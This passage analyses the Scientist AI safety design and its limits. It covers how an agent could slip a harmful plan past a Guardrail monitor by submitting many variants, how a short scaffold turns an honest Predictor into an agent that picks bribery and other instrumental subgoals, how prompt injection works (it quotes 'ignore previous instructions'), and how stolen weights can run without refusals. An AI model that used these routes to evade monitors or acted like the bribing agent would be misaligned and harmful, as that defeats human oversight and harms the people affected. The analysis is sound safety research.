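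The reply is much weaker when the Guardrail has to restrain an agent, because a capable agent searches for gaps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this to people looking for loopholes in a law when it is in their interest. An agent can also exploit errors in the Guardrail's estimates. Suppose the Guardrail wrongly accepts 1% of harmful plans. If an agent can submit 1,000 versions of a harmful plan and the errors are independent, at least one version has a more than 99.99% chance of passing. Limiting the number of attempts would help, and a rejected plan could count as evidence against the next one.

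The 2025 paper requires the Guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. It also proposes that the Guardrail use extra computing time on suspicious cases, generating explanations and artificial examples to correct its estimate before it decides. Neither measure helps if the harm falls outside *H*, because that harm gives the Guardrail no grounds to block the action, even if the Predictor forecasts the outcome perfectly.

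### How a question-answerer becomes an agent

An old objection to oracles is that people can build an agent out of one. With a Predictor, they need only a short program:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask how likely a chosen goal is if someone takes each action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the context and start again.

The Predictor provides the intelligence, the program provides the goal and the means to act, and the context provides the memory that the Predictor lacks. Every answer can be honest, and the Predictor's training can remain consequence-invariant.

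Suppose a company uses the program to win a contract for the town's water meters. The Predictor correctly estimates a 30% chance of success if the company cuts its price, 35% if it improves the design and 60% if it bribes an official. The program chooses the bribe, although nobody asked for one. If it picked actions at random in proportion to these probabilities, it would still choose the bribe 48% of the time. If renting more computers or delaying a rival would raise the chance further, it would choose those too. The system around the Predictor therefore has the instrumental subgoals that the design keeps out of the Predictor itself.

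*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that asking for action plans can bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a formal reward, because choosing plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward. The paper also warns that the system may exploit loopholes in its safety rules if its goal is hard to achieve safely. People may build such a system by accident, for instance by automating a series of questions they used to ask by hand.

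An honest Predictor gives the Guardrail one advantage, because the same Predictor can estimate both how well a plan would work and how much harm it would do. If the company disguises the bribe as a consulting fee, the Predictor can rate the plan highly only by predicting that the official will treat the fee as a bribe, and it can use that prediction to estimate the harm. A separate, less capable monitor might miss that the fee is a bribe. But a mistake in the Predictor's model of the world would affect both estimates, and a program that picks the most promising plan from a long list will tend to pick plans for which the Predictor's estimates are too optimistic.

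Earlier work had anticipated much of the problem. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered restricting the questions put to an oracle, but this depends on recognising dangerous questions, and each step of the program above may look like an ordinary request for a forecast. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom conceded that an oracle can be turned into an agent, since one that is faithfully obeyed acts as a genie. The 2025 paper goes further by describing this conversion step by step and proposing that another instance of Scientist AI check the questions and answers. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues excluded agentic scaffolds from their safety theorem and left the safety case for those scaffolds to future work. Their proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor therefore does not show that a system built around a safe Predictor is safe.

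*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* similarly argues, about governance, that no theorem about training can prove that nobody will add a scaffold. This is correct, and equally true of the older designs. A low-bandwidth oracle that can only choose from a list is already suited to the third step of the program.

### When the user is the danger

As Bostrom had noted, people can misuse an AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives examples such as designing biological weapons and writing propaganda for particular groups of voters. Honesty does not prevent such misuse, because the user wants accurate answers. The 2026 theorem does not cover harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.

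The Guardrail can still cover some misuse if the designers define *H* broadly. One example of *H* in the 2026 paper is a concentration of money, computing power or political influence in a single actor, which may be the AI or somebody else. But the system's owner would normally write that definition and set the limit, and the owner may be the actor the Guardrail ought to restrain.

Contextualization may help against outsiders trying to take control of the system through its inputs. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor should treat them as something the page's author wrote, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect partial protection, but they note that attackers might corrupt the training data on a large scale or target the software that does the contextualizing.

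Someone who obtains the Predictor itself faces fewer obstacles. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and although users often get around this, the refusals are part of the model. Developers cannot train a Predictor this way, because penalizing a correct answer for being dangerous would violate consequence-invariance. All its refusals come from the Scaffold, and anyone with a copy of the network's weights could run it without the Scaffold.

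The physical controls that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended for confining an oracle would make the weights harder to steal, but would not stop a lawful owner from removing the Guardrail for military or commercial reasons. For that case, the 2025 paper relies on legislation, regulation and international treaties, and it states that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse or with the conversion of Scientist AI into an agent.
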